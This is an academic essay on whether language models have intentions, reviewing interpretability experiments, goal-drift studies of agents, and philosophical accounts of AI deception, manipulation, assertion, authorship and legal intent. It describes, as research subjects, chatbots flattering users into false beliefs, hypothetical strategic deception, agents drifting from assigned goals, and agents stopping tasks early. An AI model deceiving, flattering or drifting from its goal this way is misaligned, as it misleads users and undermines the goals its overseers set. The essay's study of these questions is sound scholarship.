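Friedman and Duede consider internal findings of this kind too fragile to identify mental states. They object to the common method of listing the features of a belief, desire or intention and then looking for an internal state that has them. They cite research on belief in which a classifier seemed to detect from a model's activations whether a statement was true, but researchers had trained it only on affirmative statements, and it failed on negated ones. Later classifiers did better, but Friedman and Duede doubt that such tools can distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes, as a lawyer might accept that her client is innocent. We tell these apart in a person by looking at how she behaves when the evidence or the stakes change.

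They make the same point about intention, arguing that studying the "habit" feature in isolation will not show whether it is a rival to "rabbit" or a backup plan. Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, they say that nobody would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. They would start by studying the model's behaviour across many kinds of conversation, varying the prompts, the available tools and how much of the earlier conversation the model can still use.

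This objection is partly right. The rhyming result comes from one model and about half of the poems, and researchers did not find the same pattern in Qwen-3's couplets. A few striking examples are weak evidence of how language models write in general. But this is a reason to repeat the experiments in more settings, and some researchers have. Todd and colleagues tested their vectors in 20 other prompt formats. In prompts with no examples, the vectors raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, though the results varied considerably between formats. Ma and Rui's experiments are also useful, because intervening on internal states revealed that most models relied little on the rhyme information at the line break.

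The best reply is that we cannot answer the question from behaviour alone either. A model that chose "rabbit" at the line break could write the same couplet as one that found it at the last moment. Observing more couplets would help, but only an intervention can show which state the ending depended on. The control conception also requires an investigator to show only that the state controls the output in the right way, not that it fits into a human-like psychology.

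Friedman and Duede want researchers to combine work on internal mechanisms with behavioural tests. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which studies a language model that has to find its way to a goal on a two-dimensional grid. They test its behaviour and analyse its internal representations.

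### Which clauses have evidence

The experiments give good support to some clauses of the control conception and do not test others.

| Clause | Function vectors | Rhyme features |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state | Supported | Supported |
| Target | Supported: a task | Supported: an ending for the line |
| Starts and sustains behaviour | Starts it, but the evidence on sustaining is unclear | Supported over one line |
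| Keeps account of progress | Not tested | Not tested |
| Corrects behaviour | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ends on success or giving up | Not tested | Not tested |

Todd and colleagues' tests in ordinary sentences leave it unclear whether a model sustains a function vector itself, because the researchers added the vector again for every new token. The vector for French sometimes led GPT-J to keep translating after it had finished the word in question. This does not show that the state would continue after success without their intervention.

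The influence of the "rabbit" features lasted in a different way. The features were active only at the line break, but attention heads can use activations that the model has already computed, so the features could influence each later word without staying active.

Replacing "rabbit" with "green" shows that a different target would have produced a different line. The model therefore meets Bishop's sensitivity condition, but so does the robot with fixed steps, which could not recover from a shove. To test whether the model can recover, researchers would have to disturb the line after it had begun. For example, they could leave the "rabbit" features alone and force the line to start "His hunger was a very bad", which is easy to finish with "habit". If the model instead added words until "rabbit" made sense, but not when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, that would be evidence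 that the state was correcting the line.

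## Whether artificial systems monitor and keep to their goals

The experiments on function vectors and rhymes did not show whether the states that steer a model's output also track its progress, correct its course and last until it succeeds or gives up. Another experiment at Anthropic comes closer to testing this. Researchers inserted a word into a model's response and checked whether the model treated the word as its own.

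### Disowning a word

Chatbot software sometimes lets users write the beginning of the model's answer, which is called a prefill. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models what word came to mind when they read a sentence, but prefilled the answer with a random word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically replied that it was an accident.

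To find out what this reply depended on, Lindsey first obtained a pattern for "bread" by recording the models' activations when a user asks about bread and subtracting the average for 100 other words. Lindsey then reran the conversation, adding this pattern to the activations while the model processed the original sentence, before "bread" appeared. The model now disowned the word less often. In the examples Lindsey presents, it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

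Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Planting the pattern for an unrelated word had less effect, so it is unlikely that any interference at all makes a model more agreeable. Planting the right pattern after "bread", while the model processed the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect either. Of the nine Claude models in the study, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 changed their answers the most, and many of the others did so to a smaller degree. (All nine are well behind the best models of late 2026.)

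The written conversation was identical with and without the planted pattern, so the difference in the answers must come from the activations. The model seems to compare the word in its answer with a state it was in before answering. This result bears on tracking because a feedback loop makes the same kind of comparison between a target and a measurement. But the model makes this comparison when someone asks about a word it has already produced, and the experiment gave it no chance to correct the word.

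It is also unclear what the earlier state is. Lindsey describes it as the model's prediction of its next word, and calls it an intention because the system draws the chatbot's words from those predictions. But noticing that a prediction was wrong does not require an intention. Someone can notice that a friend got the punchline of a familiar joke wrong without ever having intended to tell the joke herself. Alternatively, the planted pattern might make the sentence itself seem to be about bread. The model might then infer from the sentence that "bread" was a natural thing to say, without using any earlier plan. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, but a model could copy it perfectly and still associate it with bread.

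*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026), a follow-up study on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, adds a little evidence. The researchers gave the model open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. In 50 runs of each request, the version trained as a chatbot settled on the same topic far more often than the version trained only to predict text. The researchers then forced some answers to begin with a different topic, such as "Haggis is", and asked the model whether someone had prefilled its answer. In five subject areas, the model's probability of replying "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99. When they replaced the stored activations for the open request with those for a request specifically about the forced topic, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. They also produced the opposite error by swapping in activations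 from a request about something else when the model had chosen its topic freely. The model then wrongly reported a prefill in all eight areas they tried, though not at every timing of the swap.

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored activations as the model's intent. But they replaced activations for the user's words, and these activations also represent what the user asked for. An answer about haggis fits a request about haggis, whatever the model had planned to write. The experiment shows that the model compares its answer with something stored earlier, but not that this is its own aim. A better test would let the model choose a food and then change only the activations that represent its choice.

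The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, which suggests that the model makes this comparison only when it needs to report on it. Llama also continuously represents how surprising the latest token was. When the researchers strengthened this representation, the model's next predictions became less certain. An answer forced onto an unplanned topic also left the model less certain over the next few hundred tokens. This is a kind of running check, but becoming less certain is not the same as returning to the planned topic. The two mechanisms are also separate, because the part of the swap that changed the verdict lay entirely outside the activations that represent surprise.

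Critics have raised doubts about a related experiment, in which researchers plant a concept in a model and ask whether it detects one. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that models often detect a planted concept but misidentify it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether such models represent their own states at all or merely react to an irregularity. Merely reacting to an irregularity would not explain the prefill result, which depends on which concept the researchers plant. The control conception also does not require the model to represent a state as its own. The robot that halves its distance to a mark, for example, compares two numbers without representing either as its own.

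### Crossing a grid

Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, a text map of a square grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The 300 grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares wide and from completely open to maze-like, and the model tried each one ten times. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves lay on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on the largest. The figure was 100% in open grids and 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

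Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. So the model could pursue a means to its goal, but an object that only looked like a means could distract it.

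The model's own mistakes provide some evidence of correction, although the researchers did not push it off its route. In one set of grids without a key, 75.5% of runs reached the goal, but on average only 74.3% of the moves in a run were optimal. If every successful run had been perfect, the average would have been at least 75.5%, so some successful runs must have contained wrong moves that later moves made up for.

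This kind of correction does not require memory, because the model, like the chess program, saw the whole current position before each move. When the researchers hid distant squares, so that the model had to remember where it had been, it retraced its steps and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Its written reasoning almost never mentioned past moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a far more capable model from late 2025, also backtracked needlessly and returned to known dead ends. These models kept track of their progress when the map displayed it, but did so poorly when they had to remember it themselves.

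Arghal and colleagues trained classifiers on the model's activations to see what it represented. One classifier reconstructed a rough map of the grid, with up to about 76% of the squares correct. Even on the largest grids, it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been right on the reconstructed one. In those cases the model may have been heading for its goal with a faulty picture of where things were, like the robot whose sensor reads 1 m too high.

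Another classifier estimated the remaining distance to the goal with an average error of about three steps, which is the kind of information an account of progress would contain. A third predicted upcoming moves. After the model finished its written reasoning, this classifier predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance.

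To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid in which the goal or the model was in a different place. Replacing them in one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while replacing them in every layer at once always did. But replacing every layer at the map tokens is much like showing the model a different map, and replacing every layer just before the move is much like giving it a different decision. Neither intervention isolates a goal, and nobody has yet found anything in this model that corresponds to the wheeled robot's stored destination.

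### An agent built to have intentions

In *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent* (2024), Jan Tekülve and Gregor Schöner instead started from a theory of intention and designed a neural network around it. The network controls a robotic agent that explores a small world and paints objects in desired colours. An intention in this network is a pattern of activation that sustains itself because the active units excite one another, so it can outlast the input that started it and is not extinguished by small disturbances.

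Each intention also prepares the network to detect when that intention has been fulfilled. Tekülve and Schöner base this on the philosopher John Searle's idea of a condition of satisfaction. For an intention to paint an object blue, the condition is that the object is blue. When perception matches the condition, the units that detect the match become active and suppress the intention. The pattern then collapses and the next one can begin.

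On the control conception, this agent is a clear case of intention. We can identify the state that sets the target, what sustains it, and the event that ends it. But the agent's world is tiny, and it has these states because its designers built them in. Language models can do far more, but investigators have to search for such states in them and may find that no single state performs all these functions.

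### Work that lasts for days

By late 2026 language models were carrying out projects that would be hard to explain unless the models had some way of keeping to a goal. One such project concerned Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, but nobody had put the whole proof into a form that a computer could check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude did this in 11 days, working "largely autonomously". It wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

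"Claude" here means a team of dozens of agents, each a copy of the model with tools and a task. In November, Martin (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents had produced such a proof again, using general tools and a shared database. This took 30 hours. Imperatrice (2026) describes the team in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* as one leader and 999 assistants with no human directing them.

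Lean rejects any proof with a gap in it, so an agent finds out immediately whether an attempt has failed. A project of this size must have involved many failed attempts, and the agents had to replace each one that mattered. The system as a whole therefore tracked its progress and corrected its errors. However, Lean did much of the monitoring, and the result does not show which part of the system held the goal.

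The quality of such monitoring matters a lot when no perfect checker exists. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build 108 browser games from written descriptions, and a typical game took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 scored almost the same on tests of the games' code (59.4 and 59.8 out of 100), but players strongly preferred GPT-6 Astra's games in blind comparisons. Kimi K3 had done most of its checking with tests that never displayed the game, while GPT-6 Astra mostly built the whole game and ran it. An agent that checks only the code can miss faults such as a camera that points the wrong way.

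### Measuring drift

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. Bai and colleagues looked for it in their development logs. They divided each run into quarters, sampled actions from each quarter, and had a language model judge whether each action still served the task and whether it followed the agent's original plan. The table gives the percentage of actions that met each criterion on the largest tasks.

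| | First quarter | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, serves the task | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, follows the plan | 100 | 100 | 96.2 | 91.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, serves the task | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra, follows the plan | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Kimi K3, serves the task | 84.5 | 94.0 | 98.8 | 96.2 |
| Kimi K3, follows the plan | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 |

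None of the three agents drifted from its task as the hours passed. GPT-6.1 Sol departed from its plan towards the end, but nearly all of the unplanned work still served the goal, and the agent had usually received approval for it after writing the plan. Under the control conception, we would expect this pattern from an intention, since keeping to a goal sometimes requires changing the plan. However, the scores depend on a language model's judgement, and nobody tried to distract the agents.

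In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit for an imaginary investment fund, then sent them messages urging them to reduce emissions instead. No shares were both profitable and low-emission, so every investment served one aim at the expense of the other. If an agent invested its whole budget, its drift score was the fraction it put in low-emission shares, so 20% in those shares gave a score of 0.2. Over 30 rounds, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, drifted, but the newer models stayed at zero apart from small fluctuations.

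The newer models were less reliable when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Each model received the record of GPT-4o-mini's 30 rounds, presented as its own decisions, and continued for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a longer variant, agents had to pursue low emissions first and profit later. Most models recognised that the goal was now profit and invested new money accordingly, but they did not sell the low-emission shares they had inherited, much as the robot with fixed steps never makes up the distance it lost to the shove.

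The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer agents in Bai and colleagues' study may cope better with an inherited mistake. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one reason such mistakes are hard to catch is that drift builds up from actions that each look sensible at the time. The paper's remedy is a second agent that learns to watch the first and correct it.

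A drift score measures faithfulness to an assigned goal, which is not quite the persistence that matters for the control conception. Menon and colleagues also changed a model's written goal from profit to low emissions after 15 rounds, without drawing attention to the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. They failed to follow the new assigned goal, but the result is slight evidence of persistence. They may have held on to their old goal, or they may only have continued the pattern of their earlier decisions. Researchers could test between these explanations by putting such a model in a situation where repeating its earlier kind of trade would lose money.

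### Notes, activations and software

For an agent that works for days, the controlling state cannot consist of activations alone. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the surrounding software periodically replaces the history with a summary or starts a new session. The model then computes new activations from the text it receives. Since the weights are the same for every task, only the written record carries the goal of a particular task from one session to the next.

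Anthropic advises having Claude keep a progress file during long scientific projects, and calls it the agent's "portable long-term memory". The file records the current state of the work, completed tasks, and failed approaches. Without a record of the failures, later sessions try the same approaches again. Another version of Anthropic's advice adds that on long projects the agent needs a way to know whether it is making progress.

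Such a file looks much like the wheeled robot's stored destination. An investigator could edit the target in the file overnight and see whether the agent spent the next day working towards the new one and finding ways round obstacles. If it did, the file would be setting the target. The investigator would also have to change the original task description, or the agent might notice the conflict and ignore the edit.

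Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, removed a written plan altogether. In Arjmandi's system, a language model suggests goals and ordinary code stores them as a plan, which the model consults when choosing its moves in a video game. The model abandoned the plan on 0% of its moves when the plan was stored and on 100% when it was removed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, mainly because the model without a stored plan never saw the plan it was scored against, so it could hardly have followed it. The result also comes from one game, the score was defined in only two of the three runs without a plan, and no version of the system completed a level.

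Even if a file sets the target, the file alone does not intend to reach it. A model has to read the file and act on it, and some other component has to measure the results. The surrounding software may also supply the persistence. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would finish tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could process. Engineers had the software clear the model's context and let it start afresh. In another Anthropic design, one agent plans, a second does the work and a third evaluates it, and they pass written documents between sessions.

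The control conception requires an intention to be internal to a system, but that system need not be the neural network. For long projects the best candidate is the whole agent, including the model, its files and the software that runs it. Somebody might object that a man's shopping list would then contain one of his intentions, but there is more reason to count the files as part of the agent than to count the list as part of the man. If the man loses his list, he still intends to go shopping and can probably remember half of what was on it, whereas an agent that loses its task description and its files between sessions keeps nothing of the goal.

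Within a single answer, by contrast, the state that makes the difference can be in the activations. Planting "bread" in Claude's activations changed its reply although the text stayed the same, and replacing "rabbit" with "green" there changed a whole line of verse. In a long project, a written goal probably produces activations that guide each step, and the steps produce new notes.

### Are the dispositions stable enough?

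Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), hold that beliefs, desires and intentions require internal representations and robust dispositions to act. They think language models have internal representations, but they find the evidence for robust dispositions inconclusive by two standards: that of interpretationists such as Dennett, who judge by behaviour, and that of representationalists, who also require internal states that cause the behaviour in the right way. The most favourable evidence Goldstein and Levinstein discuss comes from models playing strategic games, which they think suggests stable dispositions but does not establish them.

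Their caution is understandable, because a model that plays one game consistently might have a lasting preference or might be responding to how the game was described. Menon and colleagues found a similar effect of wording in their trading simulation, where GPT-5-mini did not keep fully to its goal under one version of its instructions but did so consistently under a more explicit one. A model's tendency to obey the higher-ranking of two openly conflicting instructions did not reliably predict whether it would resist drift elsewhere.

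The evidence has grown since 2024. An agent that works on one proof for 11 days has a disposition that survives many changes of circumstance. However, the disposition is to pursue the goal in its instructions, and different instructions would have produced a different disposition. It can still count as an intention on the control conception, because an intention can come from somebody else and last for only one task. It is harder to credit the model with desires of its own, since these would have to show up across many tasks.

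### Whose intention is it?

Jacob Andreas, in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), argues that a model trained to predict text learns to infer the goals of the text's likely author. If a letter begins with a complaint about a late delivery, its author probably wants a refund, and a model that represents this goal will predict the rest of the letter better. When the model continues the letter itself, this representation influences the words much as an author's intention would. On this account, the model has a directive state, but that state represents the aim of an imagined customer.

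Others extend the idea to chatbots. Asvin G. and Lindsey describe a view, which they trace to Murray Shanahan and others, that a model is a simulator that can produce any character in its training data. On this view, the helpful assistant is one of those characters, and the model has no special connection with it. Henry Shevlin's *Three Frameworks for AI Mentality* (2026) discusses three views of chatbots: that they merely play roles, that they are mindless machines, and that they are minimal cognitive agents.

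Asvin G. and Lindsey think training a model as a chatbot changes how it relates to the assistant character. They had five chatbot models process answers written by all five, and measured how certain each was about every next word. Each model was most certain on its own answers. A version of Llama trained only to predict text showed no such difference. Llama was also more certain when it was playing the same character that had written the text, such as a pirate or a scientist, and most certain when both were the ordinary assistant. They interpret this as a shift from simulating a character towards "enaction", in which the model treats its outputs as its own actions.

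The results fit that interpretation, but familiarity could also explain them. Developers train a chatbot mainly on the assistant's answers, so it has the most practice predicting those words. Asvin G. and Lindsey accept that familiarity contributes to the effect. They also used fairly old models and simple questions, and do not know how the effect changes when an agent's own words alternate with long documents and tool output.

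The control conception lets us ask more directly what the controlling state is aimed at. Suppose a model writes a story about a thief who tries to open a safe and fails. If some state in the model keeps the story on course for this ending, its target is the thief's failure. That is an author's aim, whereas the thief's goal is to open the safe. Now suppose the model is playing an assistant whose job is to delete old files, and it has a tool that really deletes them. If a deletion fails, it tries another command, and it stops when the files are gone. Here the character's goal and the target of the controlling state are the same. Similarly, an actor playing a pickpocket who takes a real wallet from someone in the front row has still taken a wallet, even if he did it in character.

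Even so, the model may be pursuing the deletion only because such an assistant would. One way to test this is to give the model good evidence that a convincing assistant would fail at this point in the conversation. A model that was only playing the assistant would then let the deletion fail, while one that aimed at the deletion itself would keep trying. If the model does keep trying, the intention belongs to the system that is deleting the files, even if the assistant began as a character in its training data.

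## What would follow if a machine had intentions in this sense

Suppose researchers establish that a system has a control intention to delete a company's old files. People consider what a person intended when they decide whether she lied, whether she made a binding contract and how severely to punish her. They use the concept of intention for different reasons in these practices, and some of the practices don't require it, so the finding would not necessarily matter to all of them.

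### Deception and manipulation

On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions, so several recent definitions avoid or weaken these terms.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines deception only by its effect on the reader. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has all the publicly available information on the question and enough time to think about it. Tarsney does not assume that she would reason well, because that assumption could let developers or regulators impose their own views about what is rational.

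Suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance that a seahorse emoji exists, and would lower that to 2% after studying the official list. A chatbot's answer that raises her estimate to 95% is deceptive, because it leaves her 93 points away from 2% instead of 58. Exaggeration can be deceptive too. If she starts at 50% on another question and the evidence would bring her to 70%, an answer that takes her to 99% leaves her 29 points away from 70% instead of 20.

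*A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) adds that a system capable of deception must at least be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Systems that meet this minimal condition differ in their skill, learning, inclination to deceive, explicitness of deception and awareness of their situation. As in Dung's account of agency, the goal need not be a state that directs behaviour.

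Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, keeps the structure of the traditional definition but uses less demanding states, called g-beliefs and g-desires. A g-belief that *p* and a g-desire for *q* have the joint function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about *q* if *p* is true. It must also be possible to change either one and get different behaviour. A thermostat has a g-belief about the current temperature and a g-desire for the one on its dial. An animal's alarm call that always triggers flight involves neither, because the information and the response cannot vary separately. A system strategically deceives someone if

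1. its behaviour causes her to g-believe something false, or keeps her from learning the truth,
2. the system g-believes that it is false, and
3. the behaviour results from the system's g-desire that she believe the falsehood and its g-belief that behaving this way will make her believe it.

Manipulation raises a similar problem. Jessica Pepp and colleagues argue that machines can manipulate people without having intentions. On the simplest version of this view, manipulating someone means influencing their desires in a way that bypasses their rational decision-making. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a Cardiff University blog post by Pepp and colleagues, gives a counterexample. Someone triggers Daniel's sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early days of a former relationship. That person has bypassed Daniel's reasoning but has not manipulated him.

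Pepp and colleagues want to revise the view to exclude Daniel's case without reintroducing intentions. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* describes a related approach, which requires manipulation to be non-accidental, meaning that the influence is explained by a function to affect people. Shouting "Hold the door!" has such a function because the speaker wants someone to hold it. Targeted advertising software can have one even if nobody intended its effect on a particular person. A good lecture has one too, so the function isn't sufficient for manipulation, but it does explain why Daniel's case is different.

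Thormann's main example makes it possible to compare all four accounts. Suppose Unicode, the standard list of computer characters, contains no seahorse emoji, but people on internet forums remember one. A user asks a chatbot whether it exists. The chatbot says yes, supplies a link to a forum, and convinces her. We can imagine three explanations:

- **Mistake.** The model learned from the forums and represents the emoji as real.
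- **Habit.** The model represents the emoji as missing, but training rewarded it for agreeing with users, and this user seemed to remember one.
- **Steering.** The model represents the emoji as missing, and a state in it selects whatever evidence will make her believe otherwise.

| | Mistake | Habit | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsney | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Dung's minimal condition | Met if her false belief serves a goal, such as pleasing users | Met on the same condition | Met if her false belief serves a goal |
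| Thormann | Not strategic deception, because the model g-believes its answer | Not strategic deception, because no g-desire about her beliefs is at work | Strategic deception |
| Pepp and colleagues | Probably not manipulation, because the link appeals to her reasoning | Manipulation if the agreement works by flattering her and persists because flattery works | Manipulation only if it bypasses her reasoning |

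Thormann objects that definitions based on behaviour count mistakes as deception. This objection matters less for Tarsney, who wants a strict standard for AI-generated statements and is not trying to say when a machine is dishonest. Dung agrees that if a system has beliefs, they are more relevant than its goals.

A control intention is not necessary for deception in Tarsney's sense and not sufficient for it in Thormann's. In the mistake version, the model might well have a control intention to convince the user, which would lead it to try a second source if she doubted the first. A sincere teacher has the same kind of intention. To deceive in Thormann's sense, a system also needs a descriptive state that represents what it is saying as false.

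Tarsney points out that a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Thormann accepts this, but thinks that strategic deception is a better guide to which systems will be dangerous, because a system that tracks what people believe can adapt its lies to them. The seahorse case supports Thormann. Suppose the user finds the official list and says the emoji isn't on it. The model with a habit of agreeing would probably tell her she is right, whereas the model with the steering state would look for another way to convince her, perhaps by claiming the list is out of date. Tarsney's definition is therefore more useful for judging a statement, while finding a control intention helps predict what the system will say next.

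### Assertion

Calling a chatbot's answer a lie implies that the chatbot asserted something, and many philosophers deny that chatbots can assert anything. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) imagine ants that happen to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. The ants have asserted nothing, partly because they did not intend to say anything.

Some theories of meaning require elaborate intentions. According to Paul Grice, a speaker must intend to produce a belief in the hearer, intend her to recognise that intention, and intend that recognition to be part of why she forms the belief. The steering state in the seahorse case would count as the first of these intentions, but a system could have that state without the other two. The states that researchers have found for tasks and rhymes don't count as even the first, because their targets are pieces of text, not a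 hearer's beliefs.

Butlin and Viebahn, in *AI assertion*, require instead that a speaker's audience be able to sanction it. Williams and Bayne explain that this means listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think some chatbots might meet the first two conditions, because people rate their answers during training. But a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints would also meet them without asserting anything. To meet the third condition, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something, and having a control intention guarantees neither.

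However, chatbots do much of what people do when they assert things. They defend their claims, explain them and withdraw them when someone shows them to be wrong. Users also distinguish a chatbot's statements from its stories, since a falsehood is a fault in a factual answer but usually not in a short story.

Williams and Bayne propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion, for speakers who have only some of the features of assertion, or have them to a limited degree. A toddler asked what she did today may answer "Zoo!" She understands the word and takes correction to some extent, but less than her older brother does, and it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne think current chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with a different mixture of abilities. They cite function vectors as evidence that language models have states that play part of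 the action-guiding role of intentions.

Williams and Bayne prefer this to two other compromises. One treats a chatbot as a proxy. If a father sends his daughter to a shop to ask for flour, for example, he is really the one asking. But for most of a chatbot's answers, there is no person who could be the one making the assertion. The other compromise treats users as playing make-believe, as children do when they pretend a cardboard box is a fire engine. They object that this makes a chatbot no closer to being a speaker than a calculator is, and that it differs from a calculator only in being a better prop.

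Mitchell Green and Jan Michel argue that speech acts do not come in degrees, since nobody can partly promise or partly bet. This is a good point about individual acts, but Williams and Bayne are mainly describing a capacity, which can come in degrees even if each act does not. A learner can get gradually better at driving, for example, although she either stops at a given red light or doesn't.

The concept of proto-assertion does not settle who is answerable if a hospital's chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating chatbots as proxies leaves such responsibility gaps open, and that responsibility for what a chatbot says seems to belong to the chatbot itself. He thinks that either chatbots do not really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

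### Authorship

A common argument against AI artists is that making art is essentially intentional and current AI models have no intentions, so they cannot make art. Claire Anscomb (not to be confused with Elizabeth Anscombe) gives a version of this argument about artistic creativity. In her view, an artist has to apply know-how and judgement to the task at hand, and an AI that cannot form intentions cannot do this.

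*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) defends the second premise by pointing out that language models produce text by sampling from probabilities. This argument is no stronger than Keshet's similar point about random draws. The paper also says the models have no inner lives, which limits their ability to produce original ideas that would matter to a person's emotional experience. This claim concerns experience and originality more than intention, though it may be a serious criticism of the models' poems.

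In *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, Williams, Rajcic and colleagues challenge the second premise. They distinguish three kinds of intention that philosophers have considered necessary for authorship, and argue from empirical evidence that all three may arise in at least some generative models. They conclude that if these models are not authors, a lack of intentions is unlikely to be the reason.

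Whether a control intention is enough for authorship depends on what is intended. An intention to end a line with "rabbit" is about a word. A poet may also intend the line to be funny, and intend to write a poem at all. If authorship requires these broader intentions, the evidence about "rabbit" shows only that a narrower kind is possible. Researchers could look for an intention to be funny by blocking one joke and checking whether the same internal state leads the model to another.

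The first premise is also open to challenge, at least for creativity. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) argues that people can be justified in calling a work's maker creative without perceiving intentions behind the work, although perceived intentions are an important reason for doing so, especially with humans. Its searches of books and online news show that writers now readily call generative AI creative. This evidence about how people use the word does little to weaken the argument about authorship, because someone could accept that a machine produced something new and valuable and still deny that the machine is the author.

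### Law

Courts must decide cases about AI before philosophers agree about machine minds. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts don't need that agreement. They describe legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility and find it used this way in three areas of American law.

In contract law, intent separates binding agreements from casual talk. In the 1954 case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Under statutes on electronic transactions, companies can make contracts through software without a person reviewing each one. If a company's software agent orders 1,000 chairs, the company's decision to use the agent supplies the intent. The agent does not need a control intention, since a simple ordering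 program would also bind the company.

In criminal law, intent helps determine how much blame someone deserves. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for state laws, ranks purpose above knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Purpose is the category closest to a control intention. But courts can also convict a corporation by attributing an employee's mental state to it, even if no state of the corporation itself guided the crime.

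Tort law, which covers compensation for harm, uses a wider notion of intention than the control conception does. In tort law, a person intends a harm if they know with substantial certainty that their act will cause it. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire is substantially certain to destroy his neighbour's car. Tort law holds that he intends to destroy the car, while the control conception can treat its destruction as a side effect.

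Gervais and Nay also tested whether an AI agent behaves in ways that courts take as signs of purpose. In 50 trials, the agent had to build a working web server with a login system in a test environment with missing software, file permission errors and other faults. The agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it hardly ever retried a failed command unchanged. It succeeded more often when all four types of fault occurred at once than when the faults were mild, apparently because in those trials it abandoned its approach and started again with a new one. In some trials where it gave up, it had already written complete code that the damaged environment could not run. Gervais and Nay compare this to an attempted crime that circumstances make impossible, which can still be intentional.

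These behavioural results are good evidence of persistence and correction, but they do not identify the state that held the goal. Gervais and Nay would say that a court does not need to identify it. They ask whether treating the conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of a particular legal rule, and the answer can differ between rules.

Gervais and Nay keep the question of attribution separate from the question of legal status. AI systems can already run limited liability companies in several American states, but the legal person is the company. Gervais and Nay oppose personhood for AI systems and would attribute their conduct to the people and firms behind them, much as an employer has to pay for harm that an employee causes at work. This approach suits compensation better than punishment. Paying for the harm does not make an employer share the employee's guilt, and it would be unfair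 to convict an engineer of murder because her software pursued a goal she knew nothing about. For criminal law, Gervais and Nay favour offences of recklessness and endangerment, which concern the decision to deploy a risky system.

### Moral status

A moral agent is answerable for what it does, while a moral patient is owed concern for its own sake. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent. A being could conceivably be an agent without being a patient, so evidence that it is one is not automatically evidence that it is the other.

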